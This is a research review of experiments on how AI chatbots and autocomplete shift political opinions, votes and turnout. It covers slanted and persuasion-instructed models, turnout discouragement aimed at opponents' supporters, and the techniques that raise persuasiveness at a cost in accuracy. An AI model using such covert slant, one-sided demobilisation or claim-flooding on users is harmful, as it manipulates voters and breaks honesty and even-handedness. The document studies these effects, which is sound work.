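| Usually supported by conservatives | Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| | Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Usually supported by liberals | Democrats | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| | Republicans | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.42 |

Slanted models shifted participants' opinions in five of the eight comparisons, including three in which the slant ran against the participants' own party. The effect was significant in all four comparisons where the model opposed a policy, but in only one of the four where it supported a policy.

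This probably has more to do with the comparison group than with objections being especially persuasive. The neutral model raised support for the two liberal policies among both Democrats and Republicans, so the liberal model had little room to raise it further. Fisher and colleagues suspect a similar ceiling for Republicans who discussed a conservative policy with the conservative model.

Even the neutral model moved people in both parties in what the researchers count as a liberal direction, though it refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions in the Political Compass Test. The researchers attribute this to people getting few cues from party leaders on such obscure subjects. A conservative who learns that the Lacey Act imposes criminal penalties may simply like it. If so, the shift was "liberal" only in the sense that liberals usually support these policies, and the neutral answers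 may not have been slanted.

In the budget task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They proposed a split, received the model's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. Participants changed their splits most when the model's slant opposed their party. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

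| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Between their first and final proposals, each group moved about 8.5% of the money towards the other party's usual priorities. When the researchers compared the slanted models with the neutral one instead, 12 of 16 differences were significant at the 5% level. The exceptions were Democrats' spending on safety and welfare with the conservative model, and Republicans' spending on veterans and welfare with the liberal model.

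The budget was easy to change because it was imaginary and nothing depended on it. The instructions also invited people to get advice, which may have made them more willing to defer. Both tasks measured opinions immediately after conversations that averaged five messages.

About 54% of the people who had used a slanted model said afterwards that the models were probably or definitely biased. The researchers found no sign that these people's opinions had shifted less than the others', although people who reported knowing more about AI shifted somewhat less on one type of policy. The sample was too small to rule out a modest protective effect from noticing the bias. Because noticing was not randomly assigned, people who noticed may also have differed in other ways.

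### Models with no instruction to persuade

Fisher and colleagues deliberately slanted their models. The ordinary lean of a commercial model might be too weak to matter, and two experiments that tested this reached different results.

Potter and colleagues had 695 registered US voters discuss Biden and Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The researchers asked the models to discuss the candidates' policies and did not tell them to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, each participant divided 100 points between the two candidates to show their leaning. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. When the researchers counted everyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a vote for that candidate, Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%.

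Biden's lead grew by more than the average shift in scores because a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a whole vote for him. About 24% of neutral participants moved towards Biden, and about 4% of Trump's supporters left the Trump group. Biden's supporters hardly changed, partly because many had already given him all 100 points.

A comparison with the control group gives a more reliable estimate of the effect. Those 240 voters wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without using a model. Compared with them, voters who talked to a model increased Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. That could still matter in a close election if the effect lasted and reached enough people, but it is much less dramatic than the change in the simulated lead.

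It isn't clear that the models' slant caused the shift. GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least of the three models in conversation but had the largest effect relative to the control group. But among voters who started out neutral, more favourable answers about Biden were associated with larger shifts towards him. Some Trump supporters found the answers so one-sided that they became more supportive of Trump. The candidates and models have since changed, so the study is now mainly useful as an early sign that a model might influence voters without being instructed to.

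The latest version of the paper by Aldahoul and colleagues reports an experiment with more recent models and 1,523 US participants. Each participant considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, software randomly assigned them to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation, and then asked whether they supported or opposed it. For each topic, the researchers chose the models that had given the most conservative and most liberal answers in their earlier tests. In some conversations, they gave the model a hidden instruction to argue for its side. In others, they instructed it only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

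Across all these conversations, participants moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side. The researchers call this at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising, but acknowledge that the advertising studies measured votes or views of candidates, not positions on policies. The average obscures a large difference between models instructed to argue a side and models given no such instruction. Without the instruction, the models had no apparent effect (an estimated −0.2 points), and adding it increased the shift by 10.6 points.

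For the uninstructed models, the odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). A small effect remains possible, since an odds ratio of 1.17 would raise support from 50% to about 54%. But the interval excludes the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. A balanced conversation with Claude 4.5 Sonnet also made no detectable difference compared with no conversation.

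This is good evidence that the models' ordinary behaviour had little effect on these participants, but it doesn't show that slanted answers are harmless. Only 50% of the uninstructed conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60% when it had instructions to argue. A model can choose the conservative option on a survey question and still give a fairly balanced account of the issue in conversation. If that happened often, participants saw little slant.

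The same point may help explain why Potter and colleagues found an effect. In their experiment, all three models favoured Biden during the conversations, whichever candidate the participant supported. Participants also discussed candidates instead of policies, and dividing 100 points can show changes too small to turn opposition into support. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

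Aldahoul and colleagues found, contrary to their prediction, that people moved less when a model argued against their own party. This fits common sense better than the large cross-party shifts in the budget task, but it needs replication because the result held only when the researchers pooled the conversations with and without instructions, and their pilot study had pointed the other way.

### Suggested wording

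A writing assistant can put slanted words into the user's text. Autocomplete in email programs and word processors suggests the rest of a sentence, which the user can accept by pressing a key. The user is still the author and can reject every suggestion. A slanted assistant is therefore a nudge, because it makes one opinion easier to write without ruling out any other.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, set up to favour either a positive or a negative view. Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote without help to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

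Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only about 12% entirely from the model's suggestions. Some probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the slant had the largest effect on those who wrote fastest. But the slant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences, so haste explains only part of the result.

The difference also appeared in a survey after the writing task, in which about 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The positive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the negative one by 0.19. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so the effects may be smaller for a topic like abortion.

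Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose views matched the suggestions, only 10% denied that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. The figure rose to 30% among those whose views the suggestions contradicted, but more than half of that group still called them balanced. Most participants also said the assistant hadn't changed their argument.

To avoid committing people to a position, the researchers waited until after the writing task to ask what they had thought before it. By then, the assistant had slightly influenced what they recalled. The comparison with the control group is still valid because participants were randomly assigned, but some of these comparisons are weaker because it is less certain who had agreed with the assistant from the start.

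Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, later ran two experiments with 2,582 participants. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), the second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. Its topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The AI assistant's autocomplete suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who received them shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not.

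The first experiment tested whether opinions shifted simply because people learned new arguments. All 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received the model's suggestions as they typed, some saw a list of its arguments before writing, and some wrote unaided. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, shifting opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale relative to writing unaided.

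Writing with the assistant therefore seems to add to the effect of the arguments. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations in an interview with Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The first two explanations also don't easily account for the shift in opinion among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to shift their opinions, or it may have changed what they wrote in their own words. This comparison deserves some caution because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused them all may have differed from the rest to begin with.

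Again, most users didn't notice the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias before or after the task didn't reduce the shift, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, as saying "nothing helped".

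Naaman also suggested to Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That may be true if their votes change, but the experiments measured opinions on issues, which can change without changing anyone's vote. They also measured those opinions soon after a single writing session, so they don't show whether the shift would last until an election or grow with daily use.

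### Asking which party to vote for

Some users ask a model outright for a recommendation, and how often they do so seems to depend on the task. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 48% of participants asked for the model's opinion when they had to decide a budget as mayor, compared with about 6% in the opinion task. A voter filling in a ballot also has to make a decision, so their position is more like the mayor's.

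The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. It gave four chatbots the profiles of invented voters and compared their recommendations with those of established online voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's right-wing Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance of GreenLeft and Labour. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. Some other parties, including the centre-right Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their positions.

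As in the Danish and Japanese tests, the chatbots favoured particular parties rather than one side of politics, so an average left-right score could miss the bias. It disadvantages the parties in between and the smaller ones on either side.

A voting guide asks every user the same questions and scores the answers by the same rule, so others can inspect how it reached its recommendation. A chatbot can recommend different parties to two people with the same views, and its explanation may not describe how it chose the party. Voting guides also simplify politics, though, and a chatbot that disagrees with one isn't always wrong.

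None of these tests measured whether real voters would follow the advice. Chatbots don't always give such advice, and in the Princeton study of the 2026 US midterms, ChatGPT hardly ever endorsed a candidate outright. But an answer that names no candidate can still favour one through its choice of facts, as Marta's two summaries do for the housing bill.

### Learning or being steered

A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful. Most of Fisher and colleagues' participants began by asking what a policy was, and people who learn what a policy does should sometimes change their minds about it. A critic could say that these experiments mostly measured the effect of learning about the policies.

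The results from slanted models don't fit that reading well. On conservative policies, the liberal and conservative models moved Democrats in opposite directions relative to the neutral model. Suppose that a full and fair account of the evidence would leave the average Democrat at some level of support. At most one of the slanted models could have brought Democrats closer to that level than the neutral model did. Participants may well have learned true facts from both models, but at least one group learned a misleading selection of them.

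For models without partisan instructions, the objection is stronger. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested it by comparing conversations with chatbots to deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after giving them balanced briefing materials and letting them discuss policies in small groups and question competing experts. Any change in their answers should give some indication of what people would think with more time and information.

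The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, benefits, voting rules, climate and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

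About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0–10 scale, the average person's answers moved by 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These figures count shifts in either direction, so they include the normal variation in how people answer the same question twice.

Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after conversations with the models as it did in the deliberative polls. This association was significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It didn't appear among people who had discussed travel, which suggests that it came from discussing the policies.

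Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable. It does make it less plausible that the influence is purely manipulative. But, as the researchers acknowledge, two processes can move people in the same direction for different reasons. If the experts who prepared the polls' briefing materials and the texts that trained the models shared a political lean, that lean could produce the same association. The researchers also found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects, so the models either have little individual slant in such conversations or share one.

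The effects on disagreement were less similar. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After conversations with the models, it hardly changed (+0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly with the models, but the rise was not significantly larger than in the group that discussed travel (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but they didn't test this explanation.

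The benchmark also provides little evidence about deliberately slanted models, because the researchers gave the six models only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. It could still help investigators find a slanted model. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining individual proposals on which a model moves people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, especially when the shift would benefit the company that made the model. A difference like this wouldn't prove manipulation, since the model might have newer or better information than the poll's participants had. Investigators would still have to read the conversations and check which facts the model left out.

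## Arguing for a candidate and changing vote choice

A chatbot can also argue openly for a candidate. The user explains what matters to her in the election, and the model builds its case around those reasons. In one conversation about the 2024 US presidential race, a participant thought that Democrats were encouraging open borders. The model, instructed to support Kamala Harris, first acknowledged that this was a common worry, then called the idea that Harris supported open borders a misconception. It wrote that she wanted better border technology, legal routes for immigrants, and action on the poverty and violence that make people leave home.

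This example comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. They tested such conversations before three national elections.

### Three elections

In the US experiment, 2,306 participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and wrote why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it. A model received these answers and argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again and said how they would vote.

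Sources differ on whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They did according to a Nature Asia press release (2025), but according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told US participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real instructions only afterwards. Participants could probably tell which candidate the replies favoured, though some may have been less guarded at first.

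In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a model that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre before the 2025 federal election. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to a model that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki before that year's presidential election. The table shows the difference between the groups assigned to opposing models, with 95% confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures are for models that were free to use facts.

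| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (100-point scale) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Stated vote for the more left-wing candidate (percentage points) | Harris: 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | Carney: 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Trzaskowski: 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Stated vote for the more right-wing candidate (percentage points) | Trump: 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | Poilievre: 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | Nawrocki: 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

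The two models shifted preferences in opposite directions, so each one's effect was smaller than these figures. In Canada, for example, preferences shifted 4.6 points towards Carney after conversations with the pro-Carney model and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after conversations with the pro-Poilievre model.

In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee pointed out that a committed supporter can give up two points without conceding much. The results for stated votes partly address this concern. Participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to a model that supported her, and 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump after talking to one that supported him. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

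For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. This comparison makes the chatbots look somewhat more persuasive than they are, because participants were paid to talk to them and stated their votes immediately afterwards, and nobody checked how they actually voted.

### Why the US effect was smaller

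The effect was most likely smaller in the United States because people had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. Participants' earlier ratings and the details of their assigned conversation together accounted for 94% of the variation in their final preferences there, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Almost all of that 94% came from the earlier ratings, since the conversations had only a small effect. Another referee noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people often assume strong opinions about Trump are hard to change.

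A fourth experiment makes it less likely that Americans are resistant to persuasion by chatbots. About 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs with a model. Among those who began without an extreme opinion, people whose model argued for a yes vote ended up 23 points more supportive than people whose model argued for a no vote. Even strong opponents became 15 points more supportive than a control group, whose model argued that cats are better than dogs.

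Differences in design probably explain part of the gap between countries too. About half the US participants discussed a personal quality instead of a policy, and these conversations were less persuasive. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that the two models' groups differed by about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 1.9 when it was about personal qualities. The conversations in Canada and Poland focused on policy, so it is fairer to compare the 10 points found there with 3.8. The US models also had to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, which may have left less room to argue for their own candidate.

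### What remained after a month

More than a month later, 84% of the US participants answered the questions again. The researchers compared each person's change since the start of the study with their change immediately after the conversation, and found that about a third of the original shift in preference remained. If the effect had disappeared completely in everyone who didn't return, the figure would be about a quarter.

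This method counts all changes in people's answers, including any that the model didn't cause. Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids that problem. By this comparison, the difference in preference was about 26% of its original size, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The effect on stated votes for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points (0.4 to 5.5), while the effect on votes for Trump had disappeared. Some of the persuasion probably lasted, but this experiment was too small to show how much.

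### What makes a model more persuasive

Lin and colleagues showed that conversations with a model can change stated votes, but did not show which features of a model matter most. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) investigated this in a much larger study, using policy issues instead of candidates. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models.

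Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers calculated each model's effect by comparing these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The next table shows how much each change to a model or its instructions added to that effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
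| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness: open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness: commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models on successful persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
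| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies to each message. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicts which reply would change the person's mind most, and the software sends that one. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need to own one of the largest models, but it does need data from earlier conversations to train the second model.

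Model size affected persuasiveness less than some people had feared. Among open models that the researchers had refined in the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among commercial models, which their developers had refined in different ways, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger.

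Personalisation also added little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also used details such as age, gender and party in training. These methods added only 0.4 points to an effect that was 8.5 points without personalisation. When Lin and colleagues told the models in the Polish experiment not to adapt to participants' concerns, the difference between the two groups fell from 9.9 points to 8.4, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

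A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

### The number of claims

Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any of seven alternative instructions did. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two well-known methods, moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences.

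Hackenburg and colleagues think the instruction worked because it led models to make more checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. Across the instructions they tested, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions.

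This relationship doesn't prove that the claims changed people's minds, because telling a model to use evidence may also change its tone and the length of its replies. Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly in Canada and Poland by barring some models from using facts. One of these models compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water and to a gardener tending the economy.

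When the researchers barred the models from using facts, the difference between the groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Under this restriction, the model that supported Nawrocki had no detectable overall effect, and his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. However, the researchers had also barred these models from using reasoned argument and counterevidence. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoned, factual case is more persuasive than metaphors and encouragement, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to facts alone.

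### AI against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters, a model has an advantage over a person, who types more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a model or a human, without being told which. The humans included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, as well as competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The top performers could win up to £1,000.

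| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had advantages that few campaigners would have. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and practised on real participants. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each conversation had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written instead. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

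The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, though these two ratings fell by only about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore most likely came from the volume of information, but the limit probably changed other things as well.

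The trial used newer models than the two 2025 papers did, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude model was consistently the most persuasive, so the researchers used it in the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour. Participants talked to the model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked to the model gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

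Most of the effect on opinions had faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on new donations. If opinions of candidates fade in the same way, a conversation in the last week of a campaign would matter much more than one in the previous winter. The trial didn't test this, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that vote choice may respond differently from the outcomes they measured.

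### The cost in accuracy

In the Science study, several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those scoring above 50 as accurate. About 81% were accurate by this measure. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of open models by about two percentage points.

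The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalisation. They put it at 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the whole study.

False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims, since a model that has used up its best evidence may use weaker or invented material.

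Users can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 trial, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Errors in arguments for right-wing candidates

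In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models made less accurate statements when arguing for the more right-wing candidate. The difference on a 100-point accuracy scale was about 22 points in the United States, 5 in Canada and 6 in Poland. To check whether this was specific to the system used in the United States, the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. All 12 models were less accurate when arguing for Trump.

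These errors didn't make the right-wing models noticeably less persuasive in Canada or Poland. When models could use facts, Poilievre gained about as much as Carney, and Nawrocki about as much as Trzaskowski.

Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may contain uneven information about the two sides. If a model's training text contains more false claims by one candidate's supporters, the model may repeat them when it argues for that candidate.

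The US result may instead have more to do with Trump than with the right in general, which would explain why the difference was so much smaller in the other two countries. Each election had only one right-wing candidate, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. In the researchers' statistical model, the US difference also shrank as conversations continued, from about 35 points in the first message to 9 in the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate.

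The size of the difference also depends on how the fact-checking worked. Lin and colleagues used an AI model from Perplexity that searches the web, and it sometimes penalised statements for being one-sided rather than false. It gave 20 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's support for school choice, partly because the passage left out the criticism that such policies can take money from public schools. It also gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's openness. These penalties would exaggerate the difference only if they were larger for one-sided passages that favoured Trump.

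Some statements can't be fact-checked. One referee's example was the statement that Trump managed the COVID response effectively, which might be a factual claim or an opinion. This problem probably affects conversations about personal qualities most.

The researchers tested the fact-checker on 207 news articles. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings had a lower correlation with one another (0.62). The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge its verdicts on 80 statements from the US experiment, and on average the participants agreed with every verdict.

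This is fairly good evidence that the difference in accuracy is real, but neither test is ideal. News articles differ from a chatbot's arguments, and people who see a verdict before giving their own may be swayed by it. The US system also used Perplexity's technology to gather information for its arguments, so the fact-checker may have missed errors that came from the same sources.

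## Encouraging people to vote or to stay at home

A chatbot can affect an election without changing which candidate anyone prefers, by making some people more or less likely to vote. Political scientists call these effects mobilisation and demobilisation. For example, a model that reminds only a mayor's supporters to vote helps the mayor, even if each reminder would be harmless on its own.

A language model can affect turnout in three main ways. It can influence people's motivation by appealing to duty or habit, or by discussing whether a single vote matters. It can give or withhold practical information, such as a polling place's opening hours or how to request a postal ballot. It can also give false information about how to vote, so that someone who intends to vote misses a deadline or goes to the wrong building.

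Most experiments ask people how likely they are to vote. Their answers reflect changes in motivation and probably some of the effect of practical help, but almost none of the effect of false information. If a chatbot gives a voter a registration deadline that is a week too late, her stated chance of voting will stay at 90% until she discovers the mistake.

### A voter who is busy on election day

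Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that she has to work late on election day and may not manage to vote. A neutral chatbot would tell her when the polls open and close, whether she can vote early or by post, and the deadlines for each. It would link to the election office's website so she could check these facts, and it would offer no view on whether she should bother to vote. It would give the same answer to supporters of the mayor and the challenger.

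An encouraging reply would give her the same facts and add reasons to vote. It might mention that she has voted in every election since she was eighteen, or that a few dozen votes have decided local races. It might also ask which morning she could stop at the early voting site. The signs of encouragement are appeals to duty, habit or the importance of the race, and an effort to turn a vague intention into a plan.

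A discouraging reply might sympathise with Marta about the long day, say that one vote almost never decides an election, and suggest that abstaining is reasonable for anyone with doubts about both candidates. It might not mention early voting. Such a reply says more about the difficulties of voting than about ways around them, and it offers reasons to abstain that she didn't ask for. The strongest sign of discouragement is the omission of early voting, which would have solved the scheduling problem she described.

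All three replies could be free of false statements. One vote rarely decides an election, and some people have good reasons to abstain, so an honest answer should include these points if Marta asks whether her vote matters. The discouraging reply is manipulative if its purpose, hidden from her, is to keep the mayor's supporters at home. The encouraging reply can also be part of a political slant if the mayor's supporters receive it while the challenger's supporters get the neutral one, and nobody could detect that difference from a single conversation.

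### Reasons to abstain, for one side only

Lin and colleagues built this kind of unequal treatment into their US experiment, in which models argued for either Harris or Trump. Each model was also instructed to make participants who already preferred its candidate more likely to vote, and those who preferred the other candidate less likely. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers confirm that they did not randomise this instruction, so the opposing candidate's supporters always got the discouraging version. That version's instructions included three reasons to abstain: the effort of voting compared with the tiny effect of one vote, abstention as a protest, and the idea that conflicted or poorly informed people act more responsibly by not voting.

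Encouragement seemed to have a small effect. After talking to a model that favored their candidate, Harris supporters rated their chance of voting 2.4 points higher on average, and Trump supporters 2.6 points higher. Discouragement did not visibly lower these ratings. They rose by 0.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.2) and by 0.2 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model (−0.7 to 1.2), but neither change was statistically significant.

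The median participant on each side started at 100, which meant "definitely will vote", so at least half of each side could not go any higher. This limited the average effect of encouragement. Among participants who started below 100, Harris supporters ended 5.2 points higher with their own side's model than with the opposing one, and Trump supporters ended 4.0 points higher. The limit of the scale can't explain why the discouraging models didn't lower the average, because participants who started at 100 had plenty of room to fall.

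This still doesn't rule out an effect of discouragement, because no group in the experiment had a neutral conversation. Any discussion of an election may make people slightly keener to vote. If a neutral conversation would have raised the ratings by two points, the discouraging models cancelled most of that rise. The results for participants who started at 100 weakly suggest that discouragement had some effect. Their ratings couldn't rise, but those who talked to the opposing side's model ended lower than those who talked to their own side's model, by 0.5 points among Harris supporters and 0.8 among Trump supporters. The opposing side's models may have put a few people off voting, or the models on participants' own side may have prevented small drops.

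The researchers did not check who actually voted, and self-reports could understate how much the model discouraged people from voting. A rating of 100 might come from someone who has never missed an election or from someone who only likes to think of herself as a voter, and the second person may be much easier to discourage. Many people also regard voting as a duty, so a participant whom the model had partly persuaded to stay at home might not admit it. The same sense of duty could exaggerate the effect of encouragement, because a participant can easily raise her rating after reading about civic duty without becoming more likely to vote.

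It is also unclear how consistently the models discouraged people from voting. The study's supplement includes a reply to a participant who cared about Supreme Court appointments. The pro-Trump model first wrote that it would explore why the participant's vote might not affect the outcome much, but then wrote only about Trump's judicial record. The supplement's other example from this experiment, the pro-Harris reply about open borders, doesn't mention voting, although the participant was probably a Trump supporter. Two replies don't show how the models usually behaved, and other messages in the same conversations may have included more discouragement. The researchers coded the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies, which include an explicit call to vote but not discouraging people from voting.

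The two goals also conflicted, because a model that convinced a Harris supporter to prefer Trump and then to stay at home would have lost Trump the vote it had just won him. The researchers had expected this combination to move votes most effectively, but later suspected that the mixed message had made it less effective. They dropped the instruction to discourage voting from their next two experiments.

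The US result is therefore weak evidence about discouragement in general. One attempt, in which the models may have argued only weakly, did not noticeably reduce people's stated intention to vote. A model might discourage people more effectively if it focused on their doubts about voting instead of the candidates, or if it aroused disgust with politics as a whole.

Encouragement may still have contributed to the change in stated votes. Each model raised stated votes for its candidate by about the same amount among that candidate's supporters and opponents. Lin and colleagues suggest that opponents had changed their preferences, while supporters had become more willing to vote. More than a month later, the gap in voting likelihood between people who had talked to models backing opposing candidates had shrunk to 42% of its original size among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters.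 Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out that the gap had disappeared.

### Canada and Poland

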